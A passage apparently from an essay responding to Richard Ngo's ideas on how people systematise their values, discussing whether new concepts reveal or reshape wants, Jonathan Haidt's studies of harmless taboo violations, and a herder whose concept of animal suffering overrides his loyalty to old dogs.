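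The reader also argued that if you want a certain gear to turn once a minute, finding out what it does in the machine won't change what you want. Ngo answered that you might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, even if somebody swaps the original for a copy. The reader thought you would then be discovering what you had wanted all along. That may be right if you would have accepted the copy from the start. But if your old want left that question open, as the old model of the corridor left the middle place open, there was nothing to discover, and the new concept has helped to settle what you want.

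Another reader asked why unclear values need fixing, since people usually go with whichever value feels stronger at the time. Ngo says that we rarely try to systematise our tastes in food. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on his essay, suggests that systematising even morality may be a habit of educated Westerners. It quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about acts that broke taboos but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog. Only one of his twelve groups, students at the University of Pennsylvania, had a majority (73%) who tolerated another of these acts, involving a dead chicken. They were just as likely as other people to say that it would bother them to see it. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why such acts were wrong, they were often baffled that he needed a reason.

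The students seem to have overruled their disgust with the principle that people may do as they like if they harm nobody. The principle may have changed what they were willing to allow, but it didn't remove the disgust. The students also differed from the other groups in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that learning the principle made them more tolerant.

The most informative cases are those in which a new, simpler value conflicts with an old one. Suppose the herder feeds his sheep well, never hits his dog, and once nursed an injured crow. He then learns to think of all this as preventing animal suffering. If he starts to worry about his neighbour's pigs, he may only be extending a kindness he already had. But suppose he has always let his old dogs die naturally, out of loyalty, even when he could see they were in pain. If he now has a suffering dog put down, and would have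 done the same for his earlier dogs if he had thought this way then, the concept has probably changed how much their pain matters to him compared with his loyalty.
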